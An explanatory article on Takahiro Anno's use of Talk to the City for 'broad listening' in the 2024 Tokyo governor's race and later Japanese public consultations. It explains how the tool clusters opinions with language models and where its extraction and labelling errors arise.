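# Talk to the City in Japan: Takahiro Anno, the 2024 Tokyo election and broad listening

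## What broad listening means and how it reached a Tokyo election

Broad listening is the use of software to let one person or institution take in the views of very many people. Takahiro Anno, a 33-year-old AI engineer and novelist, made it a theme of his campaign for governor of Tokyo and explained it when he announced his candidacy at a press conference on 6 June 2024. He told reporters that election campaigns had so far been a time for broadcasting the candidate's views. He wanted to use technology to listen to the public during this one, so that everyone could spend the campaign considering what good policies would look like.

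Anno planned to rely mainly on Talk to the City, an open-source program that uses a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) to extract short points from written comments and place similar ones near each other on a map. Hirokazu Nishio (2024), a software researcher helping the campaign, quoted Anno's statement and described the program in a lecture on 14 June.

Listening was one of Anno's several proposals. According to Nishio, Anno also wanted to use My Number, Japan's national identity card, to guarantee one vote per person in direct votes. He planned to keep his policies on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and suggest changes to it, so that anyone could propose an amendment. He promised a round-the-clock "AI town meeting" and the release of all the campaign's programs after the election. In *Broad Listening, TTTC, Digital Democracy, and Plurality*, Nishio distinguishes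 online voting from software-assisted listening. He uses "digital democracy" to mean improving communication in large groups so that they can make better decisions, and says it has nothing to do with voting or majority rule.

### Copying came before condensing

Nishio derives the idea from an imbalance in the history of technology. Machines that copy a message and send it to millions of people came early. He notes that national radio reached about 70 per cent of Germany's population by 1939. No equally powerful machine helped one person take in messages from millions. When a million people write back, somebody still has to read each message, and one reader can't keep up. Handling the replies requires a machine that reduces the amount of text, and Nishio thinks language models are that machine. Anno's manifesto made the same case in a few lines. In *Presentation Script*, Nishio translates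 them as a call to update "incoming" communication as well as "outgoing".

Nishio first developed this idea for companies. In *Plurality and Polis Study Session* (2023), he described employees who look only at information from departments close to their own, because nobody can read everything. He argued that organisations grow hierarchies for much the same reason, because the person at the top cannot hear everyone and needs others to listen and relay what they heard. If software lets one person take in more, a company should need fewer layers. That last step is weaker than the rest, because layers of management also determine who may decide and who takes the blame, which a good summary cannot do.

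This history is also slightly oversimplified. Pollsters, newspapers and party branches summarized public opinion long before 2022. Nishio partly concedes this, since he treats voting as an old way of summarizing opinion, in which people write a name on paper and the winner speaks for them. He considers it a crude method from a time that had no better one, but he does not propose to abolish it because too much of society depends on it. He would rather start where change is easy. One of his examples is Suginami, a Tokyo ward where residents already decide part of the budget by internet vote. His claim is best read as one about cost and detail. For very little money, a language model can keep a sentence or two of what each person wrote, instead of reducing their opinions to one name as a ballot does.

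In the same June lecture, Nishio gave a technical reason to doubt that it keeps the right sentence. Developers train models to summarise using examples such as scientific papers paired with their abstracts, which are orderly texts by a single writer. Comments by thousands of people, each with their own way of writing, are a different kind of input, and in mid-2024 the people building such tools were still finding out by trial and error how to handle them.

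Nishio wanted broad listening to be a cycle. A politician shows a willingness to listen, collects comments and publishes a visual summary of them. People who see the summary find out what others think and that somebody is paying attention, which they have learned not to expect after a century of one-way media. They then write better comments, which begin the next round. He compared this to a rolling snowball. At the time of the lecture, only the first round was complete, and he hoped the rest would follow.

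### Polls, public comments, Polis and assemblies

Governments have other ways of finding out what people think. Suppose that a governor wants to know what Tokyo should do about childcare.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion poll | Answers from a sample of residents to fixed questions, such as whether the city should build more nurseries | A percentage for each answer |
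| Public comment procedure | Submissions on a draft childcare plan from anyone who cares to write | Officials' list of the main opinions, often with replies |
| Polis | Votes to agree, disagree or pass on short statements about childcare, some of them written by participants | Groups of people who vote alike, and the statements that divide or unite them |
| Citizens' assembly | A small body of residents who study childcare together and argue about it | Joint recommendations |
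| Talk to the City | Any written comments about childcare, from social media posts to survey answers | A map of similar points, with a short summary of each group |

The poll is the only one of these that supports a statement about all Tokyo residents. If 60 per cent of a random sample of 1,000 people want more nurseries, the true figure will usually be within about three points of that. But the poll covers only what the pollster thought to ask. If the real problem for many parents is that nurseries close before they can get back from work, it won't show up in the results unless a question mentions closing hours.

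Anyone can raise an issue such as childcare closing hours in a public comment procedure, but its weakness is in how responses are read and counted. Japan's Cabinet Office received 377 opinions, 69 of them from organisations, in a week-long consultation on draft AI guidelines in December 2025, according to its summary, *「ＡＩ指針（案）」に対する意見募集の結果概要*. Officials picked out representative opinions, edited some and answered them. The Cabinet Office's *パブリックコメントで寄せられた主な意見* (2026) reports 2,161 submissions on a draft AI code that went out for comment later that month, and notes that the total includes repeats from the same person or group. A governor who read 2,000 submissions on childcare would therefore know that people had complained about closing hours, and perhaps why, but could not tell from the number of complaints what share of parents agreed with them.

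Polis, which predates the language models, records each participant's votes as a row of numbers (+1 for agreement, −1 for disagreement and 0 for neither) and groups people whose rows are similar. It then identifies the statements that divide the groups and those that all of them accept. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, present it as an answer to the view of Athenian thinkers that citizens could not deliberate together in anything larger than a city-state. Nishio tried Polis on same-sex marriage. In that exercise, 74 per cent of participants agreed that marriage as social recognition and marriage as a matter of tax and social security are separate questions, while 11 per cent disagreed and 13 per cent were neutral. Support was 86 per cent in the group that mostly opposed same-sex marriage and 69 per cent in the group in favour. On childcare, a similar exercise might reveal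 that people who want more nurseries and people who would rather give parents cash both want later closing hours. The governor could say that both groups accept that statement, because participants voted on it directly. The result would not show whether the rest of Tokyo agrees, because the participants were not chosen at random.

A citizens' assembly, by contrast, shows what residents would advise once they know more. DemocracyNext's *Democratising city planning* describes members who spend much of their time listening and learning, with facilitators' help, and who look for recommendations that a large majority, often 70 to 80 per cent, can support. Their verdict on childcare may well differ from what a poll would have found the week before, because the assembly is meant to let them learn before they decide. It therefore shouldn't be quoted as current public opinion.

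Talk to the City works from text that already exists. It draws no sample, and its users neither vote nor meet. A map of childcare comments would show the governor that closing hours are among the complaints, how people put it, and which other complaints appear nearby on the map. It would not show whether anyone agrees with someone else's comment, or what proportion of parents do. Of the four methods, the public comment procedure is the most similar, because both take the same kind of input from self-selected writers, but in Talk to the City software does the first reading.

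Some people use the term more widely. In Vital City's *Mayor Mamdani, Here's What Mass Engagement Looks Like in Practice*, a practitioner who has overseen the use of Polis for close to a decade calls Polis itself a tool for broad listening. The article also raises a good objection to the narrower kind, which is that when many people speak to one listener, they never hear each other and so can't work anything out together. Nishio's cycle is meant to address this, but it does so only if people read the map and write again. Polis has the exchange built in, because participants read each other's statements in order to vote on them.

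### The people and the book

Anno's background suited this kind of campaign. He studied engineering at the University of Tokyo, where he belonged to an AI laboratory. He then founded BEDORE, which automated conversations with customers, and MNTSQ, which makes software for legal work. His novel about self-driving cars, *Circuit Switcher*, came out in 2022. Team Mirai, the party he later founded, describes him in an election leaflet as the founder of two AI start-ups who then served on government committees and advised on digital administration.

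The idea reached him through *Plurality*, a book by Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, and the economist Glen Weyl, with a community of contributors who wrote it in the open and waived their copyright. The book discusses broad listening in its chapter *Augmented Deliberation*, which starts from the common worry that social media shuts people into echo chambers and looks at systems that would bridge the divisions instead. The phrase is older than the book. Nishio's *Naming Broad Listening* reproduces a message in which Weyl told Nishio and Anno that the idea came from the work of his friend Andrew Trask, a doctoral student. Trask thanked them both for the credit.

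Nishio came across the concept in April 2023, in a draft by Tang. Since 2007 he had worked at Cybozu Labs, the research arm of a Japanese office software maker. He describes his subject there as software for teamwork and intellectual productivity, which prepared him for the idea. In March 2023 he had written that language models would lead to technology for reducing information. He gave study sessions on Polis in May and June. On 2 December 2023, at an event called Plurality Seoul, Tang presented a system that interested Nishio. He asked Gisele Chou about it and learned that it was Talk to the City.

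The AI Objectives Institute, a non-profit, built Talk to the City. Peter Eckersley, an Australian computer scientist, founded the institute in 2021 to steer AI towards human flourishing. He had earlier helped launch Let's Encrypt, a project that made encrypted websites far more common. After he died in 2022, his colleagues Deger Turan and Brittney Gallagher took over. The institute stresses on its *Talk to the City* page that it designed the program to summarise human opinions and not only facts.

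Tang endorsed it warmly, arguing that nobody in 2014 could have gathered so many opinions and kept all their nuances, and that doing so was now easy and cheap. Conversations inside the Taiwanese government were more guarded. In *Conversation with Vehbi Deger Turan, Isabel Hou, Jia-Wei Cui*, a transcript from Taiwan's digital ministry (moda), Turan discussed a planned feature that would let readers chat with a bot speaking for a group of opinions. He wanted a disclaimer on it, because people would object, "I would never say this." Tang answered that a paraphrase the speaker can barely accept may be the one that gets through to the other side, so building bridges involves some misrepresentation. This may be sound advice for a mediator, but it gives anyone who only wants to know what the public thinks a reason to go back to the original comments. Taiwan did not rely on the tool for legislation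 either. A speaker in a transcript on SayIt, a Taiwanese archive of official conversations, called it experimental and said the drafters of an anti-fraud law had relied on "old-fashioned reading" of what citizens had said in an online deliberation.

### May 2024 and the copyright comments

On 13 May 2024 Anno wrote to Nishio. He had read the Japanese translation of *Plurality* that Nishio had put online, a week before the English edition officially appeared, and found it useful. The same day Nishio introduced him to Haruyuki Seki of Code for Japan, which builds software for civic purposes, and the three met on 23 May.

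Nishio showed the others a Polis-style analysis that sorted anonymous answers from 110,000 people into groups. The data came from JAPAN CHOICE, an election information service. In the chat afterwards, Seki brought up Talk to the City, and Anno thought it sounded very interesting. Nishio had known about it for months but had seen someone else try it and decided it looked like too much trouble. Anno asked whether Nishio could do something with ordinary written text that the campaign might collect. Out of personal curiosity, he also asked to see the public comments on AI and copyright, which he remembered as numbering about 20,000.

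Those comments came from a consultation by Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs on a draft paper about how copyright law applies to AI. According to SOFTIC (2024), a Japanese software information centre, it ran from 23 January to 12 February 2024. Polis could not analyse the comments because it works on votes, and these were written paragraphs. Nishio studied how Talk to the City sorts plain sentences and ran it on 30 May. Nishio (2024), in *TTTC*, announced the result, a public map of 5,957 opinions from 2,013 people.

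The two numbers work out at almost three opinions per person, because the model can draw several points from one submission. A large group on the map therefore contains many points, but a few people who wrote at length can supply a good part of them. If Anno's figure of 20,000 was about right, the map also covered only roughly a tenth of what the agency received. The trial could not establish how copyright opinion in Japan divides, but it did show that one person with a free program could make a large number of legal comments browsable within a week of the meeting.

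Anno wrote that broad listening with a language model was very good for grasping a whole discussion from a large amount of text, and that public comment procedures should use it more. Seki also saw a use for it in public administration, and included the trial in a talk on civic technology at a national AI conference on 31 May. He also borrowed Nishio's hand-drawn sketch of broad listening, which shows a broadcast with its arrows reversed. The sketch later appeared in Anno's manifesto and then on television, and Nishio waived his rights to it.

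Anno's other request was to try the tool on text from the campaign itself. That became practical a week later, when his candidacy was public and people began to post about it.

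## How Talk to the City works and what the 2024 campaign did with it

Talk to the City had two versions in 2024, Turbo and Scatter. Turbo had looked like too much trouble. In *Late May 2024, a turbulent time*, Nishio identifies Scatter as the version he ran on the copyright comments, and he kept it for the campaign. Scatter's main output is a scatterplot in which each dot represents one extracted point.

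### From a comment to a dot

Scatter accepts almost any text. Nishio once fed it the paragraphs of *Plurality* as an experiment, without being sure that the result was useful. For a more ordinary case, take this invented comment from a parent in Tokyo:

> My son's nursery shuts at six and I can't get back from Shinjuku by then. And why do I have to take a morning off to hand in a form at the ward office?

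The program first sends the comment to a language model, by default OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, with instructions and a few example comments paired with the points to extract from them. The model returns a list of points, which here might include "Nurseries should stay open later" and "Residents should be able to submit ward office forms online". The second is already an interpretation, since the parent asked a question and never mentioned the internet.

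From then on the program handles the two points separately. It turns each into an embedding, a list of numbers (often more than a thousand) that stands for the meaning of the text. To compare two points it treats their lists as arrows and measures the angle between them. The cosine distance between embeddings *a* and *b* is

1 − (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

which is 0 when the arrows point the same way and grows as they diverge. With toy embeddings of only two numbers, "Nurseries should stay open later" might be (0.9, 0.1), "Childcare closes too early" (0.8, 0.3) and the point about forms (0.1, 0.9). The two childcare points are then about 0.03 apart, while the first of them is about 0.78 from the point about forms.

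A software package called BERTopic next sorts the points into clusters. It uses two methods, according to Nishio's short note on the AI Objectives Institute's tool. UMAP shortens the long lists of numbers in a way meant to keep neighbouring points together, and HDBSCAN then finds dense groups of points, even if some groups are denser than others. The nursery point would probably join other complaints about childcare, and the other point would join complaints about paperwork. UMAP also produces the two coordinates that place each dot on the map.

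To identify a cluster's topic, the program scores its words with TF-IDF, which gives high scores to words that are common in one cluster and rare in the rest. The textbook formula multiplies a word's count in the cluster by log(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of clusters and *n* is the number that contain the word. If a map has ten clusters and "Tokyo" appears in all of them, its score is zero, because log(10/10) is zero. "Nursery" scores highly if only one cluster contains it. The language model then writes a label and a short summary for each cluster.

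Nishio compares this with the KJ method, in which people write observations on cards and group them. Its inventor, Jiro Kawakita, complained that people sorted the cards under headings they already had in mind instead of looking at each card and putting it with others it resembled. In Nishio's view, letting a machine do the grouping is an easy way to avoid that habit, though his instinct was that it could not fully replace the human exercise. The organiser's assumptions can still influence the result, because a person writes the instructions that tell the model what to extract.

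### Where the errors come in

Errors can first arise during extraction. A model might turn the parent's complaint into "Tokyo should build more nurseries", which is a common opinion but not this parent's. It might also miss irony. If the parent had written "Wonderful, another app, that'll get me home by six", the model could have recorded support for the app.

The AI Objectives Institute's *Process Card* (2024), which describes the tool's uses and limits, gives some idea of how often this happens. The institute tried a version using GPT-4, a stronger model, on interviews with formerly incarcerated people in Michigan. Of the 529 extracted claims, 4.91 per cent (about 26) were inaccurate, were in the wrong category or had to be removed. After corrections, 2.84 per cent (about 15) were removed. Across its reports up to then, the institute estimated that up to 10 per cent of opinions were redundant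 or misplaced.

Those rates are tolerable for a first look at a subject, but the results in Tokyo were probably worse. The Michigan material consisted of interviews, and the person who had conducted them judged the topics. Scatter's default model was weaker, and the campaign was working with short Japanese posts by strangers. An error rate for extracted claims also leaves out anything people said that the model failed to extract.

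The clusters may also depend on the settings used. Nishio's note describes BERTopic's results as robust to the choice of settings, but in the process card the institute's team lists the number of clusters and the suggested themes among the settings it had found most useful. If the number of clusters is reduced from fifteen to five, nursery hours may be absorbed into a broader cluster called "Support for families". The simplest precaution is to run the analysis several times with different settings and trust the clusters that keep reappearing.

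Flattening lists of a thousand numbers into dots on a page inevitably distorts some of the distances between them, much as a paper map distorts a globe. UMAP keeps close neighbours together fairly well, but the gaps between distant groups mean little, so clusters at opposite edges don't necessarily contain opposite views.

Comments that appear close together also don't necessarily agree, because embeddings often reflect a sentence's topic more than its stance. A nursery worker who writes that staff are exhausted and can't stay past six may well land next to the parent. If the model labels their cluster "Calls for longer nursery hours", the label presents the worker as supporting something she opposes. This seems the most serious of the errors for a politician, because a busy reader looks at the labels.

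Readers can address most of these problems by going back to what people wrote. The institute's process card describes reports that attach quotations from individual responses to each claim, so a reader can check a label against them. The card also advises readers to treat the results as "accurate but not precise". *TTTC commentary manuscript* (Nishio, 2024) describes an additional check in Anno's campaign, where one person made a report and shared it internally so that a colleague could look it over before publication. The volunteers set up a private preview site for this, using a web host's free one-month trial.

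GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 are long out of date, and current models handle irony much better and make up fewer points. But they can't recover the post that a sarcastic reply was answering if nobody collected it, and they don't affect the flattening. They also still follow badly chosen instructions. In July 2025, somebody used a later analysis tool on questions that people had put to *AI Anno*, the campaign's question-answering chatbot. The tool's default instruction was to extract "opinions", so it produced opinions from texts that were questions. *AI anna→Public hearing AI* (2025) proposed changing the instruction to suit the material, for instance by asking only for criticisms in one case and only for questions in another.

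### The reports and the hashtag

On 12 June 2024, six days after announcing his candidacy, Anno published the first part of an analysis of people's comments on the announcement. He wrote that he now had a more concrete picture of what interested and worried people about him, and promised to keep updating the analysis. Two days later, Nishio showed it to his colleagues as an example of the tool in use. Because the comments were reactions to a new candidate, Anno could learn from the analysis how he was coming across, but it was a poor guide to what Tokyo's residents wanted from their governor.

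Anno asked people to post on X (formerly Twitter) with the tag #TOKYOAI. The campaign would collect the public posts automatically and map them with Talk to the City and other language-model tools. A tag makes posts easy to find, but the people who use it are mostly those who have heard of the campaign.

Some of the tagged posts were messages of support. Nishio's *Diary 2024-06-29* (2024) reproduces several from people who had just been to one of Anno's speeches. One person found the speech as exciting as a TED talk, another praised the cheerful atmosphere, and a third wished Anno a healthy and relaxed end to the campaign. Nishio chose which posts to keep, so they don't show how common such messages were in the whole collection. Still, their presence meant the campaign would have to separate support from suggestions before it could learn much about policy.

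The campaign worked only in Japanese. Nishio thought that listening to everyone should in principle mean accepting comments in every language and translating the results into every language, but the cost would have had no limit. He reasoned that a first experiment should be cheap, and that machine translation would increase the uncertainty already in the analysis. He also changed the program's menus to Japanese because he worried that visitors who saw an English page would leave before finding the button that switched languages.

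### AI Anno and the questions it couldn't answer

AI Anno was an animated version of the candidate that answered questions about his manifesto on YouTube. Schneier and Sanders (2026) report in *Rewiring Democracy Now* that it responded to 8,600 questions during a continuous 17-day livestream, or about 21 an hour. They describe it as trained on the manifesto. A news headline in Nishio's diary gives more detail, mentioning retrieval, in which the software looks up relevant passages and gives them to the model before it answers, and a second check for invented statements.

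Nishio had found Audrey Tang's idea of chatting with a bot that speaks for a cluster interesting, but the experience rather dull. He suspected that people weren't used to talking to a cluster with no personality and wanted to watch others try it first. He liked the YouTube format because Japanese viewers already knew how to behave with a VTuber, a streamer who appears as an animated character, and could watch other people's exchanges before joining in. The recordings also stayed online.

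The bot was also a way of collecting text. On 14 June Nishio pointed out that comments on the livestream could go into Talk to the City, although this was still only a possibility. In his speech on 29 June, Anno said the team gathered all the questions AI Anno had failed to answer, analysed them "by broad listening" and improved the bot so that it could answer them. He added that people's questions were themselves information about what mattered to them.

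Sorting unanswered questions is a sensible use of the method. It has a clear purpose, and mistakes do little harm because someone on the team still has to write the missing answers. It is less clear whether Talk to the City did the sorting. Nishio's *Digest of Anno team blog in 2024 Tokyo gubernatorial election* also lists a technical article on sorting campaign material into categories with GPT-4o, another OpenAI model. Anno used "broad listening" for the aim, which several programs could serve.

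At the same speech, someone asked about people who were uncomfortable with technology. Anno replied that AI Anno also took questions by telephone, and that his team could visit people who would not use the phone either, record what they said and add the transcripts. Talk to the City can process such transcripts as easily as posts, but visiting people takes far more of the volunteers' time. Anno had about 100 volunteers, who had come together in roughly two weeks and also had to put up posters at some 14,000 sites.

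### Changing the manifesto

The campaign kept the manifesto on GitHub, where the public could raise issues for discussion or submit exact changes to the wording. The team then decided whether to accept each change. Unlike on a Talk to the City map, anyone can see each suggestion's author and date, and what happened to it.

Schneier and Sanders count 87 accepted changes in 2024 and note that some were technical updates with no effect on policy. They don't report how many changes people suggested, so we can't tell from the count how selective the team was, but it does suggest that the document changed quickly. The team published separate lists of changes for 22 to 29 June and for 30 June to 1 July, then a complete list from version 1.0 to version 2.0. It also built a system that automatically wrote articles about the updates.

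When Schneier and Sanders asked Anno for an example of a meaningful change to his platform, he chose one about vaccines. In July 2024 a GitHub user called sumersummer800 suggested public funding to vaccinate pregnant women against RSV, a virus that can make babies seriously ill. The change appeared in the platform within a day. It can be traced directly to a member of the public, but Talk to the City played no part in it.

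Around the time of the 29 June speech, Anno also announced that his manifesto now included a full subsidy for men who chose to be vaccinated against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer. In the announcement, as reproduced in Nishio's diary, Anno doesn't say who proposed the subsidy or through what channel. It is a reasonable guess that the proposal came through GitHub, given how the team was working.

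Anno learned some things through ordinary conversation. On Oshima, an island that belongs to Tokyo, he asked people what caused them most trouble, and they told him about transport. One older resident was nervous about driving but could not manage without a car. Anno told the audience on 29 June that the island would suit self-driving vehicles because its roads would be easier to cover with good data. He had already written a novel about self-driving cars, but the visit gave him an example of someone who needed one and a good argument for his speeches. It is not clear that the visit changed any wording in the manifesto.

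None of these cases can be traced to a Talk to the City map, and the documented public contributions to the manifesto came through GitHub. The maps may still have influenced the campaign, because a cluster can change what a candidate thinks about without leaving a record. Nishio recalled that a cluster about audio data led him and Anno to talk excitedly about whether people should have rights over their voices, as they do over their likenesses. But a map contains no proposed wording, so somebody has to turn a group of complaints into a policy.

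Masatoshi Adachi, who describes himself as an early promoter of such projects in Japan, was less concerned than other critics about how hard GitHub was to use. In a post that Nishio reproduces in *Discussion of methodology vs. value equation*, he argued that GitHub works well for debates about methods and badly for debates about values. The vaccine suggestions fit his description. Someone who already wants better public health can propose a subsidy in a line or two, but someone who thinks Tokyo should spend less on health and more on something else has no obvious line to edit.

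### The result and what the team made of it

Tokyo voted on 7 July. Yuriko Koike, the sitting governor, won a third term with 2.9 million votes. Anno received 154,638, or 2.3 per cent, and came fifth of 56 candidates. Nishio writes that this was the most votes ever won in the contest by a candidate in their thirties, and also the most by a candidate with neither a supporting organisation nor experience in elected office.

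The volunteers documented their work in unusual detail, partly to help future candidates. They published their accounts, a review of AI Anno's faults, an article asking whether using GitHub had been worthwhile, and members' own lists of what to keep, what had gone wrong and what to try next. Nishio released the code for the Talk to the City reports, as its licence required. Anno also helped with a more academic review, *Comparative Analysis of the Main Candidates in the 2024 Tokyo Gubernatorial Election*, in which Miyazaki, Toyoda and colleagues (2025) compared seven candidates' activity on X and found that their strategies, posts and positions in the network differed substantially.

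Nishio made the most pointed criticism of the maps himself. In a public conversation on 8 September 2024, Anno asked him what Talk to the City still lacked. Nishio answered that people who had looked at the scatterplot had nowhere to meet, discuss it or write down what they thought. They could post with the #TOKYOAI tag and hope that someone noticed. He compared this to watching television, which is the kind of broadcasting the method was meant to reverse, and Anno agreed that it was much like reading a website.

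Talk to the City lacks dialogue between participants partly by design. The AI Objectives Institute lists this among the tool's intended limits, so a campaign that wanted discussion had to provide it separately. Nishio thought AI Anno partly did this by giving people a place to ask questions, though the answers came from the bot.

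## Later Japanese uses, forks and successor tools

### Election coverage on Nippon TV

For Japan's general election on 27 October 2024, Nippon TV's *news zero* worked with Anno's team to map what people were writing about the election on X. The team used Talk to the City to group the posts into arguments about policies, candidates and social issues. Nishio announced the day before the vote that the project had covered over 38,000 posts.

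The project produced reports on the election as a whole, on policy and on each party, and a quick one on the night of the count. According to a summary of the team's later video discussion, the software processed 60,000 posts in 25 minutes that night, and viewers saw results roughly an hour and a half later. These figures are rough because the summary was written by AI. The team filtered out spam, and people checked facts before anything aired.

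The programme also produced a better version of the software. Users could save points they liked and view the map on a phone, and the comments shown for each cluster matched it more closely. Nishio said the approach broke filter bubbles. That seems fair in a narrow sense, since viewers could see arguments their own feeds would never have shown them, though all the arguments still came from X. The approach did not address his complaint from September, because viewers had no more chance to respond to the map than visitors to the campaign's website had.

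### The Shin Tokyo 2050 consultation

Yuriko Koike won almost nineteen times as many votes as Anno in the July election, but he later became an adviser to her government. A summary of an interview that Nishio posted dates their talks to about September. On 13 November, Anno became an adviser to GovTech Tokyo, the foundation that supports the metropolitan government's digital work. Koike's press conference slides of 22 November describe his job as advising on the use of AI to collect opinions.

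Koike opened a consultation the same day. She asked what people wanted Tokyo to be like in the 2050s, to inform a new long-term strategy with the working title Shin Tokyo 2050. People could answer on X with a hashtag, through a Google form, by email or by post. Nishio's *シン東京2050ブロードリスニング* reproduces Koike's statement to the metropolitan assembly, in which she said she wanted to use broad listening in many areas of the city's work and called this project the test case.

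On 13 December, the original deadline, Koike reported that 11,388 opinions had arrived, gave people another week because of the good response, and added a second hashtag that means roughly "tell Yuriko". Her examples included a child under ten who wanted shoes that float in the air and a man in his fifties who wanted Japanese companies to have another golden age like the one during the post-war boom.

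The model had extracted 12,102 points from the 11,622 opinions on the interim map, or just over one per opinion. The copyright trial had produced almost three per person. Wishes for the 2050s usually fit on one line, so a cluster's size on this map was a better guide to the number of answers, though not necessarily to the number of people.

The final total was 27,915, so more than half of the opinions arrived after the original deadline. Publicity, the friendlier hashtag or an organised push by some group could explain the late surge, but we can't tell which from the total.

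GovTech Tokyo ran the analysis on its own fork of Talk to the City, a separately developed copy that it put on GitHub. Nishio's working notes for the project cover changes to the interface, a search function that highlights matching points, and a way to combine the clusters with what writers had disclosed about themselves. Search is more important on larger maps. On a map with 12,000 dots, someone interested in nursery hours needs to find the word "nursery" without opening every cluster. Combining clusters with attributes would let officials compare what teenagers and pensioners wrote about transport, though only for people who had given their age. The notes record what the developers were working on, and some of it may not have reached the public version.

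The metropolitan government published its final analysis on 31 January 2025 together with a draft of the strategy. Nishio announced this as an update to the strategy, but the text was still open for comment until 3 March. Officials had compared the cluster summaries with the headings of the previous strategy and redrawn them, which took the number of policy fields from 21 to 28. These are some of the changes in the metropolitan government's account of the process:

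| Field in the previous strategy | Fields in the 2025 draft |
|---|---|
| Children | Children; child-rearing |
| Culture and entertainment | Culture and entertainment; tourism |
| Urban functions | Town planning and housing; infrastructure and transport |
| Safety and security | Urban resilience; disaster prevention; neighbourhood safety; medical care |

The tourism category became the best-known result. Nishio was surprised that Tokyo's earlier strategies had no such category, and he explained that many comments near "culture and entertainment" had led to a new one. The officials describe the change as a split in an existing field, and they label only youth as new.

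Commenters were divided on tourism. One summary covers requests for more attractions, and another covers requests for self-driving cars and AI guides in many languages. A third describes worries that foreign visitors are crowding residents out, and calls to review what those visitors pay. Next to these summaries, officials listed related parts of the draft strategy: further growth in tourism, tourism at night, Tokyo as the world's best city for food, and a livelier waterfront. The list is only partial, but none of its headings is about crowding. A new category can therefore show that many people wrote about tourism without showing that some of them wanted less of it. The same weakness puts an exhausted nursery worker's comment in a cluster called "Calls for longer nursery hours".

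Other summaries kept disagreements visible. One includes both the many people who wanted more children's cafeterias, which serve free or cheap meals, and some who hoped for a Tokyo that no longer needed them. A summary about the Odaiba waterfront is less likely to reflect a widely shared wish. It lists superyachts, Formula E races, luxury hotels and hydrogen power, which looks more like one detailed proposal, or several copies of it, than ideas many people had separately.

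The officials also used "Tokyo residents" for everyone who wrote in, wherever they lived, and set aside matters outside the city's powers, such as national taxes and the electoral system.

The ordinary public comment procedure on the draft drew far fewer responses. The metropolitan government counted 261 submissions, which it divided into 582 points, or about one point for every 48 opinions in the earlier consultation. The software explains only part of the difference, because people had to read the draft before commenting on it, whereas anyone could describe their idea of the 2050s in a sentence. Officials printed a reply beside each point, which they had not done on the map. Some replies had little substance. For example, officials answered a request for a city-run children's centre in the western Tama area by promising to keep the idea for future reference.

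### Digital Democracy 2030 and Kouchou AI

Anno helped both Nippon TV and Tokyo, but a town hall without a well-known engineer needed something easier to run. In January 2025 he launched Digital Democracy 2030. In slides for a government panel, he described three open-source programs that it planned to provide from a neutral position: a stronger version of Talk to the City, a platform for large-scale online deliberation, and a dashboard showing where political money comes from and goes. Anno founded a political party in May, which made that neutrality harder to maintain.

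More than 250 people joined the project's online workspace on the first day after its public announcement in March, and a little over 500 had joined by 11 April, according to notes for a *Digital Democracy 2030 Study Group*. The volunteers included programmers, designers and municipal officials.

Anno announced the new listening tool, Kouchou AI, on 16 March. Its name comes from a Japanese word for public hearing whose characters mean "broad" and "listen". The tool keeps Talk to the City's basic sequence, from extracting points to labelling clusters. According to Nishio's *public information AI*, the developers added a web page where users can upload a spreadsheet file and choose the settings, so an official can make a report without writing code. Installation is also simpler because Docker packages the program with the other software it needs.

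The larger change is to the clusters. 江盛, 大島 and colleagues explain the procedure in *2025年度 AIラボ年次報告書*, the annual report of Hiroshima Prefecture's AI lab. UMAP first reduces each embedding to a position on a two-dimensional map. Hierarchical clustering then merges nearby points into small groups and small groups into larger ones, and the user sets the number of groups at each level. The model labels the small groups from a sample of their comments and uses those labels to name the large groups. In the lab's example, comments about building nurseries, cutting waiting lists and expanding after-school care form a small group called "A better environment for raising children". That group is combined with groups on care for the elderly and medical services under "Issues in welfare and medicine".

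On the older maps, a few large clusters hid details such as nursery hours, but fifty small ones would have been too cluttered to read. Kouchou AI's two levels solve this problem by letting readers start with a broad group and open it to find the narrower ones. However, the software reduces the data to two dimensions before it forms any groups, so distortion in the map can put a comment in the wrong group as well as in the wrong place.

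Kouchou AI can also pick out only the dense clusters, where many points lie close together. This is useful because hierarchical clustering assigns every point to a group, including odd remarks that fit none. But many people pasting the same message would also produce a dense cluster. Anno's announcement listed a defence against "majority attack" among the planned features, along with functions for public comment procedures.

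### Trials in Hiroshima and Iwate

The most informative test of the tool was in Hiroshima Prefecture, which asked residents from 12 August to 15 September 2025 how digital technology could improve work, daily life and public services. The prefecture posted interim results on its website twice while the survey was open, and credits this and publicity aimed at particular groups for the roughly 3,000 opinions it collected. This comes close to the cycle Nishio had hoped for in 2024, since people could read others' ideas before submitting their own. The prefecture then passed the findings to the relevant departments.

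The lab ran 2,953 of these answers through Kouchou AI with GPT-4o, already an old model, and extracted 3,179 points in about 15 minutes. An official said that sorting 3,000 written answers had previously taken several days. The lab also ran 4,924 X posts about the November 2025 election for governor and extracted 3,570 points, fewer than the number of posts because many contained no opinion.

The instructions given to the model strongly affected both the opinions it extracted and the names it gave to clusters. Under the standard instructions, it turned an advertisement for currency trading that mentioned the election into the "opinion" that three newcomers were competing. When a member of staff told it to leave out advertising and news, it dropped the post. Of the 20 main clusters in the survey, 16 had "digital" in their names under the standard instructions, which did little to distinguish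 them in a survey about digital technology. After staff asked for names drawn from areas of daily life, only six did, and the others included "Hiroshima's future transport and mobility support".

The same tailoring introduced a worse error. One respondent had written only "applying for bulky waste collection". With the standard instructions, the model turned this into a need for information about applications. With the staff's version, it produced a request to digitise the applications and make them simple. The staff's instructions had told the model to act as someone planning Hiroshima's digital policy, and it added an opinion that suited the role, though the respondent may have meant that. 江盛 and colleagues acknowledge that a user's intentions can enter the results this way, and they recommend publishing the instructions and naming the model so that outsiders can check. Outsiders would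 also need the original comments, since nobody could have spotted the bulky waste error from the instructions alone.

Hiroshima also found clusters that made little sense. One combined local safety with tourism, and several small ones about digital help for older people had nearly the same name. The lab suggests that an odd combination may sometimes be a discovery. That is possible, but an official should read many of the comments before presenting it as one.

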